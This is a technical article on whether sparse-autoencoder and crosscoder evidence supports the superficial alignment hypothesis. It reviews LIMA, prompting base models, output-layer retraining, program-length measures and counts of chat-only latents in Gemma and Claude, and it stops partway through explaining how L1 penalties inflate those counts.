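# Sparse feature evidence and the superficial alignment hypothesis

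## The hypothesis, the feature counts and the argument that joins them

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and that the later training which makes it an assistant mainly teaches it a manner of answering. Early support came from models' behaviour, since they needed surprisingly little extra training to answer well. From 2024 researchers added evidence from inside the models. They break a model's internal state into recognisable concepts, compare the model before and after its training as an assistant, and find that the two versions share most of their concepts. This overlap does not directly confirm the hypothesis, and following the argument that connects them requires some technical background.

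### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining gives a model the opening of a document and adjusts its parameters to assign more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that accurate prediction requires factual knowledge and reasoning, although the training procedure specifies neither. For example, to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of multi-digit multiplication. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Users can already get rough help from it by placing a question inside a transcript in which an assistant answers questions, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation.

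Post-training covers all training after pretraining and produces a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to make each response more probable given its prompt. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ its response. Preference training and reinforcement learning often follow. In these stages, the model generates responses, people or automatic graders score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The model also learns a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

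In the hypothesis's name, "alignment" means post-training in this broad sense. Safety researchers also use the word for whether a system's goals and conduct accord with what people want. To avoid this ambiguity, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write of models "adapted" to a task. They keep the hypothesis's old name only because it is already established.

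### What LIMA proposed and tested

The standard wording of the hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text in the style of a newspaper, a forum argument or a computer program. On this view, post-training selects one style from that range, that of a helpful assistant answering a question. *LIMA* draws the testable corollary that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to teach it.

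Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, roughly 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They drew 750 of the examples from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the other 250 themselves. The prompts were diverse and the responses uniform in style. For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and marked which was better or that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

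That was a striking result for so small a dataset, but the comparison is now dated because the rival responses are from April 2023. The 43% includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57%. Their preferences are also only a loose test of knowledge or of skill on hard problems. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples are enough to produce good answers, but success with a few examples does not show that a much larger post-training adds no ability. The safety results are less impressive. With 13 training examples that touched on toxic or malevolent requests, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

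*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls the hypothesis "a dominant perspective" on that stage of training. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" lack precise definitions, so its defenders have defended several different claims under the same name.

### Features, and the dictionaries that search for them

Researchers look at activations to see what post-training changed inside the model, because comparing answers cannot show this. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that Chopra studied, has 26 layers, and each activation has 1,152 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning, because it may be high in unrelated contexts.

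*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions behind the usual explanation. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space (strictly, as low-dimensional subspaces of it). The second is that a model can represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, provided each concept is active on only a few inputs. A feature is a concept that the model itself represents in this way.

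A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover the features from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Each entry in the list is a latent. The number fⱼ is how strongly latent j is active on this token, the decoder vector dⱼ is the direction it contributes, and the decoder bias b is a constant added for every token. Training brings x̂ close to x while limiting the number of active latents, either by penalizing their strength or by keeping only the k strongest. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used the second method with 65,536 latents and k = 100, so 100 latents have to account for each activation. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation they miss.

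Researchers work out what a latent responds to, such as Python code, by reading the texts on which it is most active. Every published "feature count" is a count of latents, which are entries in a learned dictionary and don't necessarily match the features in the model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned language models and found that many latents belonging to only one model were active in seemingly unrelated contexts, probably because the dictionary was too small and had combined several features into one latent.

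### One dictionary for two models

Suppose one trained an SAE on the base model and another on the chat model. The result would be two dictionaries with no ready way to match their entries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided the problem by training a single dictionary on both models, which they call a crosscoder. The same text goes through the base model and the chat model. For each token the researcher takes the two activations at the same layer, joins them into one vector of double length, and trains on that. A latent then has one activation fⱼ, common to both models, and two decoder vectors, one for each:

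ĥ_base = b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ · d_base(j)

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ · d_chat(j)

Each model has its own decoder bias in these formulas, which matters for the counts. If post-training added the same vector to every activation of the chat model, the difference between b_chat and b_base would absorb it, and no latent would reflect the change. A reader commenting on the post *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) suggested that if fine-tuning made a feature active all the time, the bias might absorb it too.

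The crosscoder also uses the same fⱼ for both models. A feature for danger might be active on accident reports in both models, but on harmful requests only in the chat model. On a harmful request, fⱼ would then have to be zero for the base model and positive for the chat model, which the formulas do not allow. The crosscoder can get round this by adding a second latent for the chat model alone, which will look new. In their post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to do this when a chat model reuses a latent in a new context. Their paper lists as a limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a truly new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has changed.

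How, then, does one decide whether a latent is new? If only the chat model has a given concept, the base reconstruction has no use for it, and training should shrink the latent's base decoder vector towards zero. The relative norm difference puts this on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the lengths (norms) of the two vectors. In the version that Minder and colleagues use, it is

score = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

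The value is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length and 1 when the base vector has length zero. They call a latent chat-only if its value is 0.9 or more, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is 0.1 or less.

| Chat norm | Base norm | Calculation | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | ½ × (1 + 0.95) | 0.975 | chat-only |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | ½ × (1 + 0.10) | 0.55 | shared |
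| 1.0 | 0.5 | ½ × (1 + 0.50) | 0.75 | neither |

When the chat vector is the longer of the two, the formula reduces to 1 minus half the ratio of base norm to chat norm. A chat-only latent is therefore one whose base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and a shared latent is one whose shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer. The wide range between these two classes is unclassified. A latent like the one in the last row is hardly new, since the base model has it at half strength, but it does not count as shared.

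These cut-offs are conventions, and they vary. Kissane and colleagues treated latents with scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared when they checked whether decoder vectors were aligned, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved "exclusive" for scores above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a different formula, the base norm divided by the sum of both norms. This formula gives 0.33 for the last row of the table, and a score of 1 marks a latent that belongs to the base model. Scores from different papers therefore need conversion before they can be compared.

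The score also ignores direction, so two vectors of equal length score exactly 0.5 even if they point in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two vectors were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspected that in those cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A short base vector also doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder can shrink a useful vector to zero. Minder and colleagues developed a check for these false positives.

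### From shared latents to superficial alignment

Lindsey and colleagues tried their crosscoder on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, and the group shared by both models was by far the largest. An argument with four premises and two conclusions is needed to get from a result like this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, and from there to the worry that alignment is shallow.

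- Premise 1: most features are shared between the base model and the chat model, and few are new.
- Premise 2: the new features concern format and style.
- Premise 3: using old features differently adds no knowledge or ability.
- Premise 4: the dictionary captures most of what changed.
- First conclusion: alignment is superficial.
- Second conclusion: alignment is therefore shallow and easily removed.

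Premise 1 can be measured, but "few" refers to a share of the dictionary, which counts every latent equally regardless of its effect on behavior. Kissane and colleagues describe a shared latent that is active at the end of acronyms in parentheses. It takes up one entry, as would a latent on which the refusal of dangerous requests depended. A small share of new latents is therefore compatible with a large change in what the model does, and premise 2 has to rule out that case. Even a handful of new features would count against the hypothesis if they carried a new skill.

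The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which counting latents cannot settle. A model might gain an ability by combining concepts it already had, just as a student can learn to prove a theorem without learning any new words. An experiment by Chopra shows how much a model's use of a fixed set of latents can change. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task. At a late layer, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through an SAE with 262,144 latents, trained on the original model, and the resulting latent activations had a similarity of 0.557. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this does not compare a base model with a chat model, and some of the drop may occur because the SAE fits the fine-tuned model poorly. The result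 does show that nearly identical activations can produce very different latent activations, but it leaves open whether the new pattern amounts to a new ability.

Premise 4 is needed because the other three concern only what the dictionary represents. The feature count would miss a change that ended up in the reconstruction error or the decoder biases. Marks and colleagues also worry that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features a model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, current tools will find a disproportionate amount of reuse. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise consider it an open question how the latents they extract relate to the computations that differ between two models.

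If all four premises hold, the first conclusion follows, in roughly LIMA's sense. If any of them fails, alignment may still be superficial, but the feature counts no longer show it. The second conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption behind the word "therefore", that whatever adds little knowledge must be easy to undo. These properties are separate, since training could make a formatting habit hard to remove, and brief further fine-tuning could erase a real new skill.

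### How far researchers take the inference

Few people who work with these dictionaries take this argument anywhere near its conclusion. The optimism began with Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found in *SAEs Usually Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that an SAE trained on a base model does almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model. This held for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Lindsey and colleagues cite that work among several results that gave them hope of finding a small set of changes against "a background of mostly unchanged structure".

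A small difference is easier to inspect than a whole model, and Kissane and colleagues expected it to contain most of the machinery that matters for safety. This is a version of premise 1, but it treats the few changes as the important part, which is almost the opposite of the emphasis in the word "superficial". Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the latents found in only one model.

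Others put more weight on reuse but don't go as far as the hypothesis. Minder and colleagues note that many earlier studies held that fine-tuning repurposes existing capabilities more than it creates new ones. They say that conclusive evidence for this "remains elusive", but later in the same paper they place the crosscoder's comparison of models among broader findings that point the same way. Marks and colleagues say that the transfer of SAEs from base to chat models is "consistent with" their theory that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. They do not deny that post-training can add abilities, and their example in *The Persona Selection Model* is Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which no character from the pretraining text would know.

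Galichin and colleagues explicitly connect their SAE evidence to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They argue that earlier support for the hypothesis was behavioural and left the mechanism unexplained, and they offer the SAE evidence as an explanation. Base-model SAEs reconstruct chat activations with only a modest loss, so fine-tuning seems to recombine old concepts instead of learning new ones, a process they call feature drift. They present feature drift as the way fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities, and they conclude from their study of refusal that fine-tuning does more than select a format. They therefore accept premise 1 but not premise 3, which rules out new abilities built from old features.

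## What "superficial" can mean, and what tests without dictionaries show

If a model gains an ability by using old features in new ways, that counts against the superficial alignment hypothesis under only some readings of "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the arguments for the hypothesis into three kinds: a few examples are enough to adapt a model, training needs to change only a few parameters, or a prompt can adapt the model without any training. Critics have tested two stricter claims, that retraining the output layer is enough and that performance stops improving after a few examples. Researchers can test all five claims by scoring a model's answers, without a sparse dictionary.

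Most of these tests show what is enough to reach a given score, not what post-training did to a particular chat model. For example, a prompt may be enough to make a base model answer politely, while the released chat model gives the same answers through changed weights in every layer. Comparing features is a way to study the released model, so it provides evidence only about what post-training did.

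### Small datasets and early saturation

LIMA's 1,000 examples are the best-known evidence that little data suffices. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply the stronger claim that a small number of examples saturates a model's performance on a task. They distrusted preference judgments on open-ended prompts, so they used benchmarks for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Returns diminish on such a curve, but accuracy does not plateau early.

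To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by whether they broke the format used in the training examples, contained faulty reasoning, or both. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and on the multi-step questions, format had essentially stopped improving after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 examples for GSM8K). They also report that total mistakes track reasoning errors more closely than format errors. But for Llama-3 8B on maths, r² is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors, and they compared only four versions of the model, so the separate error counts are better evidence than these correlations.

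The same paper shows a problem with how people measured alignment in 2023. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, with the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. On the multi-step questions, it favored the GSM8K copy. Preference tests can still reward a chatty manner over a correct answer, and LIMA's case for the hypothesis rests on them.

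Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's knowledge cutoff and wrote questions that require a model to recall an event and then reason one step further. A model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions answered 27% of these correctly. After they fine-tuned it on the events, it answered 55% correctly. That contradicts the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. However, LIMA said "almost entirely", and 100 facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

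These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends the pattern to OLMo-2-1B, a small base model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Minimal supervision on structure alone taught the model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), rejects the hypothesis most bluntly. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations. But these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert also points to the growing amount of compute used for this training. DeepSeek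 used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining its base model, and Lambert expects reinforcement learning's share to grow.

Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong and rejects its claims about small data and style, but he accepts part of its claim about where a model's ability comes from. In what he calls the elicitation theory, the base model determines most of what the final model can do, and post-training draws it out. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 almost entirely through new post-training. Lambert expects the theory to hold for the many models with lighter post-training, but not for frontier models, whose post-training uses much more compute.

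### Few parameters

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model changes, because a long training run may spend most of its effort finding a small adjustment. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give an extreme case. Their method changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W into directions, and the method keeps only the directions along which W acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂, … are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂, …, which weight matrices throughout the model can share. Reinforcement learning on 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward of right or wrong carries at most one bit per sampled answer, nearly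 all of it relevant, whereas a written solution also trains the model on a lot of irrelevant wording.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not compare a base model with a chat model. Part of the 15-point gain may also come from how the problems were posed or the answers read, since Morris and colleagues, in their results on harder maths, cite a baseline from an earlier paper that puts the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. Training 13 parameters still raised the average across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%.

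*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning also leaves most parameters unchanged, even when it is free to update all of them. This finding describes the changes training made, not only what changes would have been enough.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a strong base model may need no further training. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

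These percentages weight every token equally, much as a feature count weights every latent equally. The base model also had the advantage of continuing an answer the chat model had begun. If the chat model opens with "To find the total, we need to", the base model doesn't have to make the hard choice of approach.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models with a fixed prompt, which they call URIAL. Its 1,011 tokens contain general instructions and three example answers in a friendly, structured style. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its chat version, but the weaker Llama-2-7b scored lower, at 4.33 against 4.47. Lin and colleagues conceded that coding, mathematics and interactive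 agents might still need training.

The prompt did worse on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark that scores a first answer and a follow-up out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 and then 5.04, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama-3-70B had a similar gap. Part of the weakness on follow-ups came from the prompt, whose examples have only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two-turn examples, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the fine-tuned model's 7.73.

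They also found that the prompt contributed less than it had seemed to. With URIAL's decoding settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with them. This supports the general idea that a base model can already follow instructions, but weakens the claim that prompting makes post-training unnecessary. The gap between prompting and post-training also tended to be wider for stronger base models.

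### Retraining only the output layer

A prompt can affect the computation in every layer. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, wanted a test that left the model's internal processing alone. A language model turns the text x into a final activation h = f(x), and its output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every possible next token, l = Wh. Chen and colleagues froze f in the base model and trained only an addition to the output layer:

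l = (W_base + ΔW) · f_base(x)

They chose ΔW to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's. They call whatever ΔW can reproduce superficial knowledge, because it changes which tokens the model chooses without changing how the model relates tokens to one another. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were as follows.

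| Test | Base model | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on Toxigen (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rate of harmful answers on AdvBench (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |

Across the 7B and 13B models together, the new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% on GSM8K, a maths test. The share on maths was smaller for other models, at about a quarter for Mistral-7B and under two-fifths for Qwen-3b. The KL divergence between the base and chat models was largest over roughly the first ten tokens of the answer, where the new output layer removed almost all of it. The layer was less effective on later tokens.

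The safety result calls for some caution because AdvBench consists of harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The training questions also came from the same four benchmarks as the test questions. Still, a linear readout of the base model's final activations was enough to produce the refusals.

In one of the failures on GSM8K, a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model with the new output layer set out the steps correctly but made an arithmetic error. It added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, where the chat model got $694. Given the chat model's text up to that digit, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6. This was one of only fifteen tokens in the answer on which the two models disagreed, and most of the others were matters of style. A count like the one by Lin and colleagues would treat this token the same as the others,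 although it decided whether the answer was right.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial. Their definition is strict, because a change to an early layer counts as deep even if it alters only tone. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asks instead whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that information into an answer. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions and used probes to find out what each model represents. Probes are simple linear classifiers trained to recover a fact from a model's activations.

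Probes could tell whether statements with and without "not" were true, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models still answered as if they lacked this information, and post-training fixed that. Probes also distinguished German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models' answers did not, and here post-training made the answers worse on average.

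Laubrock then combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another to find which weights were responsible for the change. For the judgments of authorship, these weights were in the early layers of the two models he could test. He considers his results largely consistent with the hypothesis as it applies to the representation of the text, but not with the idea that post-training affects only the final stages of processing.

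### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the different readings on one scale by drawing on the theory of computation and asking how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well. They had first tried to study the hypothesis by tracking how SAE features change as a model adapts, but they gave up after some months because SAEs trained on the same version of a model learned vastly different features.

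A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring an output. The score of a program P is its average score over inputs drawn from that distribution. The complexity of T at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

When the program can also use a model with weights θ, its minimum length is written C(T_δ | θ), which does not count the weights. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits can bring it to performance δ. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would take a very long program from scratch, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose thresholds for b and δ, so they plot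 the whole trade-off between program length and score.

No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so they searched for short programs of three kinds. One kind stores a prompt, another stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and the third stores small sets of new weights. The model compresses the stored text, so an example takes few bits if the model already predicts it well. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and stored weights at the longest.

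Some of the programs are very short. The pretrained models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the largest of them, OLMo3-32B, solved 72.2%. The fixed code of a prompting program takes 3,704 bits, so a prompting program of 4,358 bits would have only about 650 bits left for the prompt. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

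Peak scores require much longer programs. Before post-training, OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits, or 0.6 megabytes, to reach its best result on GSM8K, and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, improved on GSM8K until the program reached 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, the size of all its weights stored at 16 bits each. A much shorter program would probably be enough, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed GSM8K training data at 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce nearly the same weights.

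After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits barely improved performance further. For OLMo3-7B, this is a reduction in program length of 500-fold on GSM8K and 2,500-fold on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs reach it. But the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the information had moved from the program into the weights. They ran two further tasks to separate this effect.

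The main criticisms are much weaker under this definition. Raghavendra and Lambert showed that performance takes a lot of training to saturate, which the definition allows because a task may need little information at one δ and a great deal at a higher one. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a single small image, and the largest programs hardly improved on that. In response to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a linear layer can read it out, and they found that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate.

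These replies defend a weaker claim than the one critics dispute. A short program that improves arithmetic does not show that post-training teaches only format. The measurements are also upper bounds, so they can show that a short program exists but cannot rule one out. Nobody has a good estimate of C(T_δ) without a model, so the total information a model holds about a task remains unmeasured.

### What a comparison of features should find

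Each reading can be turned into a claim about the internals of a released chat model. The table lists what a comparison with the base model should find if each reading is correct.

| Reading | Result without dictionaries | If true, the comparison finds | If false, it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data suffices | Holds for chat style, much less for maths | Any number of new features | Any number of new features |
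| Performance saturates early | Holds for format, fails for reasoning | Features and their use settle early in post-training | They keep changing as examples are added |
| Few parameters need to change | Largely holds for maths in an already tuned model | Any number of new features | Any number of new features |
| A prompt suffices | Close for some older models, with clear gaps for stronger ones | The prompted base model can use the features that the behaviour needs | Some needed features stay inactive in the base model under every prompt tried |
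| Only the output layer changes | Goes far for safety, leaves a gap on maths and factual answers | No new features and no feature drift before the output layer | New features, feature drift or a dense change in earlier layers |
| A short program suffices | Holds at good scores, less clearly at peak scores | Any number of new features | Any number of new features |
| Representation stays, readout changes | Largely holds for the judgments Laubrock tested | Shared features for the input, with new uses or new features in the readout | New features for properties of the input that the base model lacks |

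Three of the readings do not imply any particular number of new features. Small datasets can create new features. For instance, the special tokens of a chat template occur in every training conversation, so a thousand conversations may be enough for a model to form features for them. Training on billions of tokens, however, might only adjust when old features become active. The number of trained parameters does not reliably indicate how many features are new either. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained could make a dense change to activations throughout the model without adding any feature, whereas a change to a single layer might create several.

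A program too short to write out a new direction can still add one to a model, because it can store a few compressed examples and let fine-tuning produce the direction. Writing out an arbitrary direction in the activations of Gemma 3 1B would take 18,432 bits (1,152 entries at 16 bits each), four times the length of the program that lifted OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. A prompt of the same length as such a short program changes no weights, so it adds no features. A program that rewrites all of a model's weights may also leave most of its features unchanged.

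The saturation reading concerns when the model changes during training. Testing it would require comparing several checkpoints from the same run, because a single count at the end could not distinguish a model that stopped changing after 100 examples from one that changed steadily.

If a prompt can do everything that post-training does, the chat model's behaviour requires no feature that the base model lacks. The chat model may still have new features, since training could have produced the same answers in a different way. An ordinary crosscoder is a poor test because the base model gets no such prompt, so a latent that would activate in the base model with the URIAL prompt could look chat-only. A fair comparison would give the base model the prompt and check whether the latent becomes active.

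Only the output-layer reading requires that there be no new features. If post-training had changed only the output layer, the two models would compute identical activations for the same text at every earlier layer. A single chat-specific latent in a middle layer would refute this, but so would any difference between the activations, which researchers can measure without a dictionary.

The readout reading is closest to what people usually infer from shared latents. On this reading, the base model already has the features for what a text says, and post-training may add or redirect features that turn this information into an answer. A high share of shared latents fits this reading, but it does not make the change superficial in the ordinary sense, since Laubrock found that such a change can make a judgment considerably better or worse.

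## How many features are new after chat training

Premise 1 is that the base and chat models share most features and that few are new. Every published crosscoder comparison supports this to some degree. At the usual cut-offs, between 0.2% and 4.3% of latents are chat-only. The lowest and highest figures both describe the same layer of the same small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, and they differ because of how researchers trained the dictionary.

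### The published counts

Lindsey and colleagues counted the new features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Kissane and colleagues trained the smaller of the Gemma crosscoders for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and Minder and colleagues trained the two larger ones. All four crosscoders use a middle layer. L1 and BatchTopK are two ways of keeping most latents inactive.

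| Model pair | Method | Latents in dictionary | Chat-only latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | L1 | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 16,384 | 265 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 73,728 | 3,176 | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 73,728 | 134 | 0.2% |

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the base model had about as many exclusive latents as the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues identified these latents from visible clusters in the scores rather than with the 0.9 cut-off. The figure of 265 chat-only latents comes from Minder and colleagues, who applied their own cut-offs to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released. They counted 14,652 shared latents (89.4%), 98 base-only latents and 1,369 that fell between the classes. Kissane and colleagues had reported about 225 chat-specific latents in their original post.

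The results from the two L1 crosscoders for Gemma differ by a factor of almost three, and Minder and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their dictionary is more than four times as large as that of Kissane and colleagues, who also left Gemma's official chat template out of the training text because it often broke the base model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of chat-only latents are active mainly on the template's special tokens. A crosscoder trained without those tokens has little chance of learning such latents.

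### Why an L1 penalty overcounts

An L1 crosscoder adds a penalty to its training loss for each token:

λ · Σⱼ fⱼ · (‖d_base(j)‖ + ‖d_chat(j)‖)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, fⱼ is the activation of latent j, and the two norms are the lengths of its decoder vectors. BatchTopK has no such penalty and instead keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, on average 100 per token in the Gemma crosscoder. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make an old feature look new, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

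Complete Shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose it contributes 2 units to the chat activation and 1 unit to the base activation, with fⱼ = 1, λ = 2 and a loss that adds the squared reconstruction error to the penalty. A base vector of length 1 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 2, for a loss of 2. A base vector of length 0 gives an error of 1 and no penalty, for a loss of 1. This is the lowest possible loss, so training shrinks the base vector to zero. The best length for the chat vector is 1. The latent then has a relative norm difference of 1, as if the feature were entirely new, although the base model has it at half strength. With the true lengths, 2 and 1, the score would have been 0.75. The feature's missing contribution to the base activation becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

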